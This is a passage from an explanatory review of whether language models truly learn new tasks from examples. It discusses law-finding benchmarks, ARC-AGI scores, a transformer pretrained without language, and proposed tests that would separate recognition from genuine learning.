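Dou and colleagues report that finding laws in data was harder than applying stated rules. This would matter here because learning from examples also means inferring a rule. But results varied within the law-finding category. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall score, and the category's low average came from tasks based on observational records and simulated environments. A task based on an invented law also may not be a new kind of task, because a model may have read many real statutes and learned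 how to apply one. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge in their tasks is new but the reasoning ability comes from the model.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave GPT-4o and versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama rules of fictional languages but no example outputs. Some of the models' translations matched the answer key exactly. This shows that models can follow unusual instructions, although Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully guarantee the rules were new.

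#### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI comes closer to the definition of in-context learning. Its first two versions consist of visual puzzles, each with a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle in the validated ARC-AGI-2 set was solved by at least two people with no special training.

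Current models have almost solved these two versions. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, listed ARC-AGI-2 scores of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The failures of small transformers and Llama-3-8B are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do with unfamiliar rules.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When the benchmark launched in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, though Faisal (2026) writes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed a special set-up. This set-up preserves the model's earlier reasoning, while the standard one carries forward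 only the notes that the model selects (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

Some of the games are hidden, so a model cannot memorise solutions to all of them. But developers can train a model on the public games and others like them, and a hidden game is then a new member of a family the model already knows. The rapid rise in scores could come from a better general ability to learn, from practice with this type of game, or from both. Without the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

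### A language model trained without language

Training a model from scratch removes this uncertainty. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences and no real text. A different small random program generated each sequence, so the transformer had to infer the sequence's regularities from its earlier bytes. Each program contained 8 to 32 variables that influenced one another over time, with some random noise, and it turned the state of eight of them into one byte at each step.

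The transformer then received up to a million bytes of Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese or Korean. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes needs 8 bits per byte. By the end of the text, the transformer needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. It also learned from examples to compare numbers. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, and 68% when the ratio was 14 to 15.

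The transformer had trained on no language at all, so this is a strong case of transfer to a different family. But some of the improvement would occur without pretraining. Ordinary compression programs learn repeated patterns as they read a file, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compared the transformer with three of them on other kinds of data. On source code, it needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for the best of the three. On DNA, the figures were 1.94 and 1.99. Pretraining clearly helped, but only moderately. Real text also influenced the results indirectly, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of the random programs according to how well the transformer then predicted natural language.

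A Bayesian can easily accept this result. Because of the noise, the random programs give every possible sequence a positive probability, so no language has a prior of zero. But a positive prior is not enough for success. The binary digits of π also have a positive probability, and the transformer predicted them no better than a coin toss, even after a million digits. The programs can presumably imitate many regularities of text but not the rule behind π. As in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, success depends on how well something in the trained family can approximate the new data.

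### What would count as confirmation

Each account can explain a language model's success on a new task under different assumptions about the training data, so success alone does not favour one account. Wies and colleagues treat the small effect of random labels as support for recognition, but a model could recognise familiar tasks and still learn unfamiliar ones. It would be more informative to change the training data or the network and see how the result changes. The predictions in the table are inferences from the accounts.

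| Account | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Removing a kind of task and everything similar from training makes it impossible to learn in context | The model still learns it from examples, better than any trained task could explain |
| A cheap general rule | Success on left-out kinds begins when there are too many trained kinds to learn separately, and longer training on few kinds reverses it | Success depends on neither the number of trained kinds nor the length of training |
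| Shared features | Damaging features learned from other tasks also destroys the ability to learn the new one | The new task survives the damage |
| Coverage | A measure of the match between training and test, fixed in advance, predicts the error on new families | Equally well-matched families give very different errors |
| Recombination | Removing one step from training spoils exactly the new tasks that need it | Tasks that need the missing step still succeed |

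The translation experiment of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to such a test with real language, because they controlled all the training text. A stronger version would train two language models on the same text, but with every example of one kind of task removed for one of them. Deciding what to remove would still be difficult. If the task were translation from French to German, testing the recognition account would require also removing close relatives such as French to Dutch, while the recombination account would predict success as long as French to English and English to German remained.
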